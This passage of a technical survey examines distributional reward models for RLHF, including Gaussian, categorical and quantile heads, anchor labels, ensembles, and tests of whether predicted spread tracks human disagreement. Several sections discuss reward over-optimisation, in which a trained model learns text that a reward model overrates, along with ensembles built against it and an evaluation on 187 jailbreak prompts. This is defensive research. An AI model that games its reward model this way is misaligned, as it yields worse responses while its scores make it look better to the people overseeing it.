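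Suppose two responses both comply with a contested request, and one is better written. People who object to complying dislike both, other people like both, and nearly everyone picks the better-written one. If the two responses' scores have means one point apart, standard deviations of 3 and a correlation of 0.95, the better-written response would get 85% of the votes. The Gaussian head's formula, which ignores this correlation, gives only 59%, so training has to shrink the standard deviations to fit the votes. The predicted spread therefore depends both on how much people differ over the response and on which alternatives are in the dataset.

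*From Top-Right to User-Right* also notes that the normal distribution covers both differences between participants and changes in one participant's answers. A large $s$, like a split vote, can therefore come from disagreement between people or from individuals giving inconsistent answers.

### The categorical head

Siththaranjan and colleagues' other variant fixes ten possible scores, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and outputs a probability for each. With $p_i(y)$ as the probability that response $y$ gets the $i$-th lowest score, the predicted vote share adds up every combination in which the first response scores higher, and counts ties as a half:

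$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_{i>j} p_i(y_1)\,p_j(y_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i(y_1)\,p_i(y_2).$$

The loss is again the negative log probability of the annotator's choice. Unlike a normal distribution, this distribution can have two peaks, so it can represent a response that half of people love and half hate.

The formula's weakness is that it uses only the order of the ten scores. Against an opponent that always gets the fifth-lowest score, a response split evenly between the fourth- and sixth-lowest scores wins half the votes, and so does a response split evenly between the lowest and the highest. Their standard deviations are 0.11 and 0.5. Comparisons with other opponents could tell these two responses apart, but they couldn't show that the ten scores are evenly spaced. The standard deviation depends on that spacing, which is a convention.

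Siththaranjan and colleagues had to add a small bonus for high-entropy (flatter) distributions to keep training stable. Part of the predicted spread may therefore come from this bonus rather than from the votes.

### The quantile head

A quantile head outputs the scores at fixed points of the distribution, such as the value that 10% of ratings fall below. To fit the $\tau$-quantile, where $\tau$ is between 0 and 1, training compares the prediction $q$ with an observed rating $v$ and minimises

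$$L_\tau(q,v) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(v-q) & \text{if } v \ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-v) & \text{if } v < q. \end{cases}$$

When $\tau$ is 0.9, predicting one point too low adds 0.9 to the loss and predicting one point too high adds 0.1, so the loss is lowest where about 90% of the ratings lie below the prediction. If six people rate a response 1 and four rate it 5, the best prediction is 1 for the 0.5-quantile and 5 for the 0.9-quantile. A model that predicts the average would output 2.6, which none of the ten people gave as a rating.

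This loss needs a numerical rating for each response, which a choice between two responses doesn't supply. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, used datasets that rate responses on 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and truthfulness. His Quantile Reward Model (QRM) predicts 19 quantiles for each attribute, from 0.05 to 0.95, using separate linear layers on top of a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. A small network weights the attributes according to the prompt. It learns these weights from pairwise choices, using the Bradley-Terry loss on the mean of the final distribution.

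Dorka leaves training on raw, conflicting annotations of the same response to future work. Without such annotations, the predicted spread mostly reflects how much ratings vary among responses with similar internal representations. That variation may be disagreement, but it also includes differences in quality that a linear layer can't pick up.

QRM can also hide a conflict between attributes when it combines them. Dorka describes the combined distribution as a mixture, but QRM calculates it by averaging the attributes' quantiles. Suppose everyone rates a response 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness, and the two attributes have equal weight. Every averaged quantile is then 0.5, so the combined distribution has no spread. A true mixture would have one peak at 0.1 and another at 0.9. A developer using QRM to find such conflicts would have to look at the attributes separately.

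QRM fits each quantile separately, so its predicted quantiles can be out of order. For example, the predicted 0.8-quantile can be higher than the 0.9-quantile, which is impossible for a real distribution. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) cites this problem, called quantile crossing, and unstable estimates in the tails as reasons to avoid a fixed grid of quantiles.

| Head | Output for each response | Labels needed | Main limitation |
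|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Mean and standard deviation | Choices between pairs | Only one peak |
| Categorical | Probabilities of fixed scores | Choices between pairs | The spacing of the scores is a convention |
| Quantile | Scores at fixed quantiles | Numerical ratings | Quantiles can cross |

QRM scored 91.2 on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses. ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts one number per attribute, scored 90.8. Dorka suspects that QRM handles conflicting annotations better, but a gap of 0.4 points is weak evidence, and RewardBench doesn't test whether the spread of QRM's predicted distributions is accurate.

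Dorka also trained two language models with QRM as the reward, one using the mean and one using a formula that penalises low scores more heavily. The second model had higher scores at the 0.05 to 0.25 quantiles and a similar mean. But QRM provided both the training reward and the evaluation scores, so the experiment doesn't show that people would find fewer of the second model's responses bad.

### Two labelling instructions in one dataset

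Siththaranjan and colleagues call their approach distributional preference learning. They tested both of their heads on data with a known source of conflict, starting with a toy problem in which each alternative is a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone values the alternative at $a$. From 0.8 upwards, its value is $2a$ in half of the judgments and zero in the other half. The models correctly predicted wide distributions for the upper range only.

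The main experiment used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset. Annotators chose the more helpful and honest response in one half of the data and the less harmful response in the other. The hidden context is which of these two instructions the annotator was following.

At first the instruction wasn't hidden well enough. The models could work it out from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, while most in the helpfulness half were innocent requests. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons under the opposite instruction. When GPT-3.5 followed the same instruction as the human annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time, which is similar to the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their annotators.

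To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, they adapted the explained-variance statistic from regression:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[s(a)^2]},$$

where $a$ is a random prompt and response, $\mu(a)$ is the mean of its predicted distribution and $s(a)^2$ is the variance. If the means vary a lot and the individual distributions are narrow, $r^2$ is close to 1. Wider distributions bring it down. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters on each type of label and on the combination:

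| Training labels | $r^2$, Gaussian head | $r^2$, categorical head |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both heads gave the lowest value on the combined data, which is good evidence that they responded to the conflict. The absolute values are harder to interpret, because the same helpfulness labels gave 0.89 with one head and 0.63 with the other. A developer who measured 0.6 on a new dataset wouldn't know whether that was high or low.

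They then used the spread to deal with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a harmful answer from a model that would normally refuse. They collected 187 jailbreak prompts, each with one safe and one harmful response, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher. They also measured how accurately each model picked the more helpful response to ordinary prompts. To make scoring risk-averse, they replaced the mean with the 0.01-quantile, the score that only 1% of the predicted distribution lies below. With a Gaussian head this is $\mu - 2.33s$, so a wider distribution with the same mean gets a lower score.

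| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single-score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single-score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Gaussian, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Gaussian, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

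Risk-averse scoring cut the categorical model's failures from 60 pairs to 25, with no loss of helpfulness accuracy. The spread must be responsible, since the network is the same in both rows and the mean alone did worse than a single-score model. The single-score model failed on 47 pairs but was two points more accurate than the categorical model with risk-averse scoring. The Gaussian model failed on only nine fewer pairs than the single-score model, a difference that could easily be chance.

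This is probably the best evidence that a predicted spread can be useful without anyone recording the hidden context. But the experiment only ranked existing responses and didn't train a chatbot against the risk-averse score. Training would give the chatbot an incentive to find responses for which the reward model wrongly predicts a narrow distribution.

The hidden context was also which of two labelling instructions applied, not a difference in people's values. The instructions conflict sharply on harmful requests, each covers half of the data, and a language model wrote half of the labels. Disagreement over values would probably involve many smaller groups and leave less obvious clues in the text.

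### Votes leave the scale open

A more basic problem with the Gaussian formula is that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number leaves every predicted vote share unchanged. For example, a mean difference of 0.36 with both standard deviations at 1 predicts a vote share of about 60%, and so does a mean difference of 1.07 with both at 3. The loss is the same in both cases, so collecting more votes can't reveal which is right.

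This hardly matters in traditional uses of Thurstone's model, where every item has the same standard deviation and statisticians fix its value by convention. *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025), for example, sets it to 1. The convention is harmless there because nobody interprets the standard deviation as a finding, whereas in a distributional reward model the standard deviation is the finding of interest.

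Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so the unknown factor can differ from prompt to prompt. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) point this out in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* for a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which each prompt has its own level of noise. Multiplying a prompt's rewards and its noise by the same factor changes none of the choice probabilities. A developer therefore can't rely on $s$ to sort responses to different prompts, as they could if one unknown factor applied to the whole dataset.

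Suppose the votes split 60 to 40 on each of two prompts, one about euthanasia and one about fonts. A Gaussian head could output standard deviations of 3 for the first and 1 for the second, or the reverse, and fit the votes equally well, so votes alone don't determine which prompt is more divisive.

Vote shares can determine more within a prompt if there are enough responses. With $k$ responses there are $2k$ means and standard deviations, but the zero point and the scale are arbitrary, which leaves $2k-2$ unknowns. There are $k(k-1)/2$ vote shares. Two responses give one share for two unknowns, and three responses give three shares for four unknowns. Four is the smallest number of responses that gives as many shares as unknowns, with six of each. So four or more responses to one prompt might reveal which response divides people most, if the Gaussian model is right.

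Ratings of how strongly people prefer a response could help determine the scale. Khorasani and colleagues study the case where each rating corresponds to a known margin, measured in units of reward. If the margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 3 for A over C, no set of scores for the three responses can produce all of them. Under their theorem, this mismatch can determine the prompt's scale. If the last margin were 2, the scores could produce all three margins and the scale would remain undetermined. A single comparison is never enough to determine the scale, and most prompts in their training data have only one. The theorem also assumes that the model's exact comparison scores are known, but real ratings don't supply them.

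In practice a network can't learn a separate scale for every prompt, because the same layers process all of them. This may keep the spreads roughly comparable across prompts, but the comparison then depends on the network's starting weights and how it generalises, as well as on the votes.

The ambiguity affects some of Siththaranjan and colleagues' results more than others. The toy problem is mostly unaffected, because any alternative could be compared with any other, so one scale applies to all of them. The ambiguity also has little effect on the jailbreak result, because multiplying both $\mu$ and $s$ by the same factor multiplies $\mu - 2.33s$ by that factor too, which preserves the order of the safe and harmful responses. It affects the $r^2$ values more. A factor common to all prompts cancels out, but factors that differ between prompts don't. Even adding a constant to every score for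 one prompt, which changes no predicted vote, can change the variance of the means and therefore $r^2$.

This objection is serious for a developer who wants to find contested prompts in a large dataset. For an isolated pair, the votes determine only the ratio inside $\Phi$, which is another way of writing the vote share, and a single-score model can also predict the vote share.

### Anchor labels

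Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, propose fixing the scale with a second kind of label. Each response gets two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, that record whether its score is above a low threshold $\tau_1$ and whether it is above a high threshold $\tau_2$. The anchors in effect sort responses into bad, acceptable and good. The thresholds are the same for every prompt, so they provide a common unit.

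Under the Gaussian model, the probability that a response's score is above threshold $k$ is

$$q_k = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-\tau_k}{s}\right).$$

Writing $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$ turns this into $\mu - \tau_k = s z_k$. Subtracting the equation for the high threshold from the one for the low threshold removes $\mu$, and gives

$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + s z_1.$$

Two thresholds are enough to solve for the two unknowns, $\mu$ and $s$. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and that 80% of people rate a response above the lower one and 30% rate it above the higher one. Then $z_1$ is 0.84 and $z_2$ is −0.52, so $s = 2/1.37 \approx 1.46$ and $\mu = -1 + 1.46 \times 0.84 \approx 0.23$. If the shares were 95% and 10%, most people would agree that the response was acceptable but not good, and $s$ would fall to 0.68.

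Fang and colleagues train on the anchors and the votes together. They use the votes as soft labels, which record the share of annotators who preferred each response, and the anchors in a second loss that penalizes predicting the wrong quality class. They prove that the estimated means and standard deviations converge on the true ones as both datasets grow, at a speed limited by the smaller dataset. The proof assumes that the anchor labels come from the same distribution of scores as the votes.

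They first tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true mean and standard deviation of every response. They drew a random score for each response from its true distribution and compared it with the thresholds, much as if they had asked one random person. With anchors, the model recovered both the mean and the standard deviation, while the Gaussian model trained on votes alone did not. The model with anchors kept its advantage even after they changed 40% of the anchor labels to a wrong class.

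They then trained reward models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, the newer HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, using Llama 3 models of three sizes. They got the anchors from an existing reward model, Skywork, or from one of two DeepSeek models that graded each response on six qualities. These are some of the accuracies on RewardBench:

| Reward model | MultiPref, 1B | MultiPref, 3B | MultiPref, 8B | HelpSteer2, 8B |
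|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 44.7% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 87.1% |
| Gaussian, no anchors | 48.1% | 73.2% | 78.3% | 88.2% |
| Anchors from Skywork | 67.0% | 82.1% | 82.9% | 88.0% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.6% | 78.4% | 80.7% | 88.8% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.6% | 80.4% | 83.1% | 87.6% |

The anchors helped a lot on MultiPref, especially with the smallest model, which without them did worse than guessing. They made almost no difference to the largest model on HelpSteer2. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the gains were also small. The 8B models trained on MultiPref scored 60.9% without anchors and between 60.5% and 61.3% with them.

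Some of the improvement may come from learning from a better model. Skywork scores 93.1% on RewardBench, far above any model in the table, and training on its anchor labels transfers some of what it has learned about quality. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on the same labels would have shown how much of the gain this explains, but Fang and colleagues didn't include one.

They also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 500 prompts, and to train a small language model by reinforcement learning. The anchored models did better than the others in both tests. Choosing by a lower quantile gave better results than choosing by a higher one, which suggests that the predicted spread is useful. Another reward model, UltraRM-13b, scored the results, so they are evidence that the spread helps to avoid responses UltraRM scores badly, but little evidence of whether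 people disagree over those responses.

### Whether one model's score can reveal human spread

In the worked example, 80% and 30% were shares of people, but the anchors in the real experiments don't contain such shares. Skywork gives a response one score, and Fang and colleagues cut the scores at the 25th and 75th percentiles, so a given response always falls in the same class. A response in the middle class is above the low threshold with probability 1 and above the high threshold with probability 0, which drives $s$ to zero in the formula. For a response in the top class, both probabilities are 1, and the formula doesn't determine $s$.

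The trained models still output positive standard deviations, partly because they can't predict Skywork's score perfectly. If a network can't predict whether a response falls just above or just below a threshold, a wider distribution lowers the anchor loss. That width reflects how well the network has learned to imitate Skywork more than how much people disagree, so better training should shrink it even on questions that divide people evenly.

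The votes could still contribute information about people once the anchors have fixed the units. If the anchors hold the means of two responses 2 points apart and annotators split 60 to 40, the Gaussian formula gives $\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}$ of about 7.9, or 5.6 for each response if the two are equal. Spreads this large could reflect strong disagreement, or the annotators may have been nearly indifferent between two responses that Skywork happened to score very differently. Reading the spread as human disagreement requires Skywork's score to match the average person's view, which is a strong assumption on value-laden questions.

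Fang and colleagues show that the predicted means and standard deviations are strongly correlated across responses without the anchors, and that the anchors weaken this correlation. That removes one reason to doubt the predicted spread, but a standard deviation can be independent of the mean and still be unrelated to disagreement among people.

The direct test would check whether predicted spreads are larger where annotators disagree more. Fang and colleagues report no such test on real data in their main experiments or in their appendix, which covers accuracy, calibration and the number of anchor labels needed. Their data would also need changes before this test, because they discarded every pair with evenly split votes, which removes some of the most contested cases, and the votes in PersonalLLM come from ten reward models instead of people.

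The two-threshold method doesn't depend on Skywork or DeepSeek. If several people judged whether each response was acceptable and whether it was good, the shares who said yes could be used directly in the formula. Some of the spread would reflect strict and lenient raters, since people might draw those lines in different places, but it would still come from human judgments. HelpSteer2's annotators already rated individual responses on a five-point scale, so someone could build these anchors without collecting new labels.

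## Ensembles of reward models

A developer can also get a spread of scores by training several ordinary single-score reward models and comparing their outputs. The models in such an ensemble have to differ in some way.

The simplest way to make the members of an ensemble differ is to change the random seed. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained five reward models on identical data, so the members differed only in the starting weights of the reward head and the order of the training examples. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) varied the data as well. For each member, it counted every comparison either twice or not at all, with equal probability.

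In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. Putting several reward heads on one network takes much less compute. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with one head, then froze the network and trained ten heads in parallel. The first stage took 51 hours and the second took 7.

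### What the variance measures

An ensemble's members are trained on the same votes, or on random samples of them, so they differ mainly where those votes don't determine the answer. Gleave and Irving therefore use the variance between members to estimate model uncertainty. They use the members' average prediction to estimate how unpredictable the votes are.

Suppose 10,000 people vote on a pair of responses and split evenly. The Bradley-Terry loss on that pair is lowest at a reward margin of zero, and with so much data every model in the ensemble should predict a margin close to that. Their predictions then have almost no variance, despite the disagreement among people. But the models might give very different predictions on a question unlike anything in the training data.

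If member $i$ predicts a vote share of $p_i$, and $\bar p$ is the average of these predictions, the variance of a single vote has two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) \;=\; \text{average of } p_i(1-p_i) \;+\; \text{variance of } p_i.$$

With invented predictions from five members, the two questions look like this:

| | Predicted vote shares | Total | Average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ | Variance between members |
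|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly split, ample data | 49%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 51% | 0.25 | 0.24996 | 0.00004 |
| Unfamiliar question | 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

Any disagreement among people, along with indifference and careless labelling, contributes to the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ and not to the variance between ensemble members.

With limited data, ensemble spread could still be indirectly linked to disagreement, because an evenly split vote is a noisier training signal, but the direction of the link depends on the units. If each member learns from a different random sample of $n$ votes on one pair, the standard deviation of the margins is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the vote share. With 100 votes, that is 0.20 for a 50-50 pair and 0.33 for a 90-10 pair, so the pair with more agreement has the larger spread. The order reverses for predicted vote shares, whose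 standard deviation is 5 percentage points for the 50-50 pair and 3 for the 90-10 pair. All these figures are ten times smaller with 10,000 votes.

### Margins and raw scores

Variance between members also depends on whether a developer compares scores or margins (the differences between two responses' scores). Suppose three members score response A at 5, 3 and 1, and response B at 4, 2 and 0. The scores for A have a standard deviation of 1.6, but every member has a margin of 1 and predicts that A will get 73% of votes. The members' scores differ only by an added constant, which Bradley-Terry training does not determine.

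Eisenstein and colleagues point out that these arbitrary constants make the median or minimum of the raw scores meaningless. In the example, the lowest score is always the third member's. They fix this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which pushes all three members towards scoring A at 0.5 and B at −0.5. The margins don't have the scale problem of Gaussian heads because the Bradley-Terry model has a fixed amount of noise, as Fang and colleagues note.

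Banerjee and colleagues ran their ten heads on four categories of prompts from RewardBench. For each pair of responses, they calculated the variance across the heads of the accepted response's score, and of the margin between the accepted and rejected responses' scores. The scores are on a scale of 1 to 20.

| Category | Mean variance, score | Mean variance, margin | Median variance, score | Median variance, margin |
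|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 4.44 | 0.01 |

The mean variance of the margin is about half that of a single score for Chat, and 2% of it for Reasoning. If the heads made independent errors on the two responses, it would be about twice that of a single score. Much of the variation in raw scores is therefore a shift common to both responses, which does not change any predicted vote. The choice of measure also changes which prompts look most uncertain, since Chat has the lowest variance by score and the highest by margin.

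The margin columns are not clear evidence of disagreement, even though people probably differ more over chat responses than over reasoning problems. All ten heads learned from the same labels, and the differences in margin may come from how the network represents the responses. A head's margin is its weights multiplied by the difference between the network's internal representations of the two responses. If those representations are similar, all ten margins will be small, however much people disagree. The heads also trained for only half a pass over the data, so some of the variance may be left over from their random starting weights.

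### Ensembles against over-optimisation

Researchers mostly built these ensembles to prevent over-optimisation. When a developer trains a language model against a reward model, the rewards keep rising, but the responses eventually get worse because the language model learns to produce text that the reward model overrates. If only one member of an ensemble overrates a response, the others' lower scores can reveal the error.

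An early test found that an ensemble's variance only weakly predicted its error. Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on a full set of human comparisons of summaries and sampled artificial votes from its predictions. They then trained an ensemble on part of that data. Because they knew the true vote probabilities, they could measure the ensemble's error on each pair. The rank correlation between variance and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so variance explained at most 13% of the variation in error. In a separate experiment with human labels, using the variance to choose which comparisons to label worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model.

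Coste and colleagues had more success. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgement to label responses to 46,000 prompts, then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on those labels. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. When they used the ensembles to choose the best of up to 12,500 responses, all three methods improved the final quality by up to about 30% over a single reward model.

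When the experiment was repeated with a quarter of the labels flipped, the gains rose to about 75%. The plain average still over-optimised in this version, but the two more cautious methods did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods prevented over-optimisation when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

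Coste and colleagues simulated disagreement between human annotators by randomly flipping labels from a single large reward model, so nobody in the experiment had different preferences. The gains are good evidence that ensembles cope with label noise, but they don't show whether ensembles can handle disagreement that would persist if the same people labelled the data again.

Eisenstein and colleagues, using human preference data, reached a more cautious conclusion. Their 25 largest reward models for summaries had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs ranked different responses first out of 16 more than half the time. The researchers also used reward models to pick the best of many summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare each pick with the starting model's output. The larger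 model rated the pick higher in 85.3% of cases for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds, and 90% for an ensemble with different pretraining seeds.

Even the ensembles from separate pretraining runs shared errors. After the language model was trained for helpfulness, about half of its responses were lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. After it was trained on summary quality, its summaries doubled in length. All the members gave these responses high rewards, so their variance was too low to reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles often underestimate uncertainty on text far from the training data, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Low variance therefore doesn't rule out model ignorance, let alone preference disagreement.

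Later work has mostly reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one network with three heads did about as well as three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other variants, including ensembles whose members are small sets of add-on weights, and a method that averages the parameters of several reward models into one. The averaged model may be more reliable, but it gives only one score, so the spread between the original models' scores is lost. Developers can also build ensembles from DPO-trained policies, so they don't need to keep an explicit reward model just to have an ensemble.

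### Confidence intervals for a shared reward

Statistical theory can put a confidence interval around a reward without training several models. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, do this for annotators who differ from one another. For an annotator $u$, their model is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, u) = \sigma\Big(k(u)\,\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]\Big).$$

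The reward $r$ is the same for everyone. The factor $k(u)$, called rationality, depends on known features of the annotator, such as age or education. An annotator with a high $k(u)$ nearly always picks the response with the higher reward, while one with a $k(u)$ of zero chooses at random.

The loss is convex in either the reward parameters or the rationality parameters when the other set is fixed, but not in both together. Liu and colleagues therefore update the two sets in turn. They derive the approximate distribution of the estimates in large samples, from which they compute the confidence intervals. A developer can use these intervals to test whether two responses have different rewards, or to choose the response whose interval has the highest lower bound.

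The intervals measure uncertainty about the shared reward, so they narrow as the data grow, even if annotators remain divided. Suppose the margin is 3, and $k(u)$ is 1 for 60% of annotators and −1 for the other 40%. The first response then gets about 59% of the votes. With enough data, the method would estimate a margin of 3 with a narrow interval, although 40% of annotators reliably prefer the other response. Liu and colleagues describe a negative $k(u)$ as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. That may be reasonable for factual questions, but on a question about religion it would mean treating the minority's values as errors of judgement. Each annotator's $k(u)$ also stays the same across questions, so the model can't represent someone who agrees with the majority about cooking and disagrees about euthanasia.

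### The missing test

The argument that ensemble variance isn't disagreement is theoretical, and the two might still be correlated in practice. A limited search found no direct test of this for ordinary ensembles. Zhang and colleagues compared how well several reward models tell contested pairs from agreed ones, but none of the models was an ensemble. Fang and colleagues count ensembles among distributional reward models, but didn't include one in their comparison. Gleave and Irving knew how evenly the artificial votes were split on each pair, but compared the ensemble's variance with its error rather than with that split.

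The test would take fairly little compute. A developer could train five reward models on MultiPref, calculate the variance of their margins on held-out pairs, and check whether it is higher on pairs where the votes split. The developer could then repeat the test with more training data. If any correlation comes from the models having seen too little data, the variance on contested pairs should fall.

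### Ensembles fitted to vote shares

There is an important exception. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train the members to differ from one another in the same proportions as the annotators. Each member counts as a vote for whichever response it scores higher, and may have its own weight $\alpha_j$. The ensemble's predicted vote share is

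$$\hat p(x,y_1,y_2)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1)>r_j(x,y_2)\big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if the average of $(\hat p - p^*)^2$ over prompts and pairs of responses is at most $\varepsilon$, where $p^*$ is the true vote share.

If people split 60 to 40 on a pair, all five members of an ordinary ensemble trained on ample data would have a margin of about 0.41, so they would all score the first response higher. In a calibrated ensemble with equal weights, three members would score the first response higher and two the second. This split between members represents the split between people, and more data should make it more accurate rather than eliminate it.

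An ensemble with one member for each annotator would be perfectly calibrated, but far too large. Halpern and colleagues prove that about $1/\varepsilon$ members are enough, up to a constant factor. In a simple version of the argument, we draw $k$ annotators at random and give each a member that matches their preferences. The share of members preferring a response then differs from the true vote share $p^*$ by a sampling error whose mean square is $p^*(1-p^*)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. Since this is an average over possible draws, at least one draw does at least this well. So 25 members are enough for an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, a typical error of 10 percentage points, however many annotators or prompts there are.

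The theorem shows that a small ensemble exists, but not how to find it. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated one is NP-hard, even with a single prompt and exact vote shares, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case.

Another theorem limits the total weight of members with extreme views, meaning those that disagree with the population unusually often, and shows that a developer can remove them without losing too much calibration. At realistic error levels, though, this guarantee can be empty. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, a member counts as an outlier only if its rate of disagreement with a random annotator is at least twice the lowest achievable rate plus 30 percentage points. In MultiPref, the average majority is 63%, so the lowest rate is about 37% and the threshold is about 104%, which no member can reach.

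Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one member at a time. They fit the first member to soft labels, subtract the ensemble's predicted vote share from the observed share, and train the next member on the remaining error. After adding each member, they recalculate all the weights. On the 60-40 pair, the first member scores the first response higher, so the predicted share for that response is 100% and the error is −40 points. This pushes the next member towards the second response, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 then reproduce the vote exactly. The method requires several votes on each pair, but not the voters' identities.

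Eight-member ensembles were trained from Llama 3 8B on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and a set of Reddit summaries, then compared with the best possible single model that always picks the majority's choice. On held-out prompts, two to four members were enough to beat that model on all four datasets, and the gains levelled off at around six.

That baseline is weak because it predicts a 100% vote share for every winner. On a 60-40 pair, its squared error is 0.16, while predicting 50% would give an error of 0.01. Predicting 50% for every pair would beat the baseline wherever the majority is below 75%. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels can predict 60%, but Halpern and colleagues don't compare their ensembles with one. Their experiments show that several yes-or-no predictions match vote shares better than one does, but they don't show that an ensemble predicts disagreement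 better than a single model's margin.

They also tested whether the members had learned different preferences. For each of 50 new prompts, every member ranked 100 responses. The rankings differed clearly within each ensemble, and were most similar for the Reddit summaries, the smallest dataset. These differences are useful if a developer wants to train a separate language model on each member and show users a range of answers, which a single predicted vote share can't provide.

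The ensemble's members still don't correspond to actual groups of people. Halpern and colleagues stress that infinitely many mixtures of preferences could produce the same vote shares, and that their method finds only one that fits. Like any method that uses only vote shares, it can't distinguish a nearly indifferent population from a firmly divided one. A developer who only wants to find contested pairs may therefore learn little more from the ensemble than from one well-calibrated margin.

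## Whether predicted spread matches human disagreement

A predicted spread is a sign of disagreement only if it is wider where people disagree. Researchers can check this by comparing a model's predicted spreads with the votes in datasets where several people judged the same responses. Few have done so, and their results are positive but weak.

### What a fair test needs

The test has to use pairs that the model did not see in training. A large network can memorise which training pairs split the votes, so testing on those pairs would make it look much better at finding disagreement than it is on new responses.

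The comparison also needs enough annotators per pair. Suppose half of the pairs in a dataset divide the population evenly and the other half divide it 90 to 10. If four people vote on each pair and any split vote counts as contested, even a detector given the true vote shares would have an AUROC of only 0.78. If 25 people vote on each pair and a pair counts as contested when at least eight are in the minority, the same detector would reach 0.98. Low scores on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which have three to five votes per pair, therefore come partly from noisy labels.

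Finally, the spread has to predict disagreement better than the margin between the two responses' scores, which any reward model already provides. It isn't obvious whether small or large margins should indicate disagreement. An even split in preferences pulls the margin towards zero, but so does a pair of responses that nobody can tell apart. People can only disagree strongly about responses that differ, and those tend to get different scores. A fair comparison would use some labelled pairs to learn which margins go with disagreement, then test that rule on other pairs.

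### Two detectors trained on every vote

In the most direct test, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

Their main model has a Gaussian head like that of Siththaranjan and colleagues, but it also learns from ties and from whether annotators' preferences were slight or significant. The model draws a score for each response and takes the difference. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one, with the same cut-offs for negative differences. The model thus predicts what share of annotators will give each of the five labels, and training minimises the KL divergence between the predicted shares and the actual ones.

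The fixed cut-offs give the scores a unit, which plain votes cannot do. If two responses have equal means and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts 38% ties and 7% significant preferences in each direction. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts 13% ties and 31% significant preferences in each direction. The vote splits evenly in both cases, but the labels distinguish mild indifference from strong disagreement. For a single pair, the labels determine only the combined spread of the two responses, not how much each contributes.

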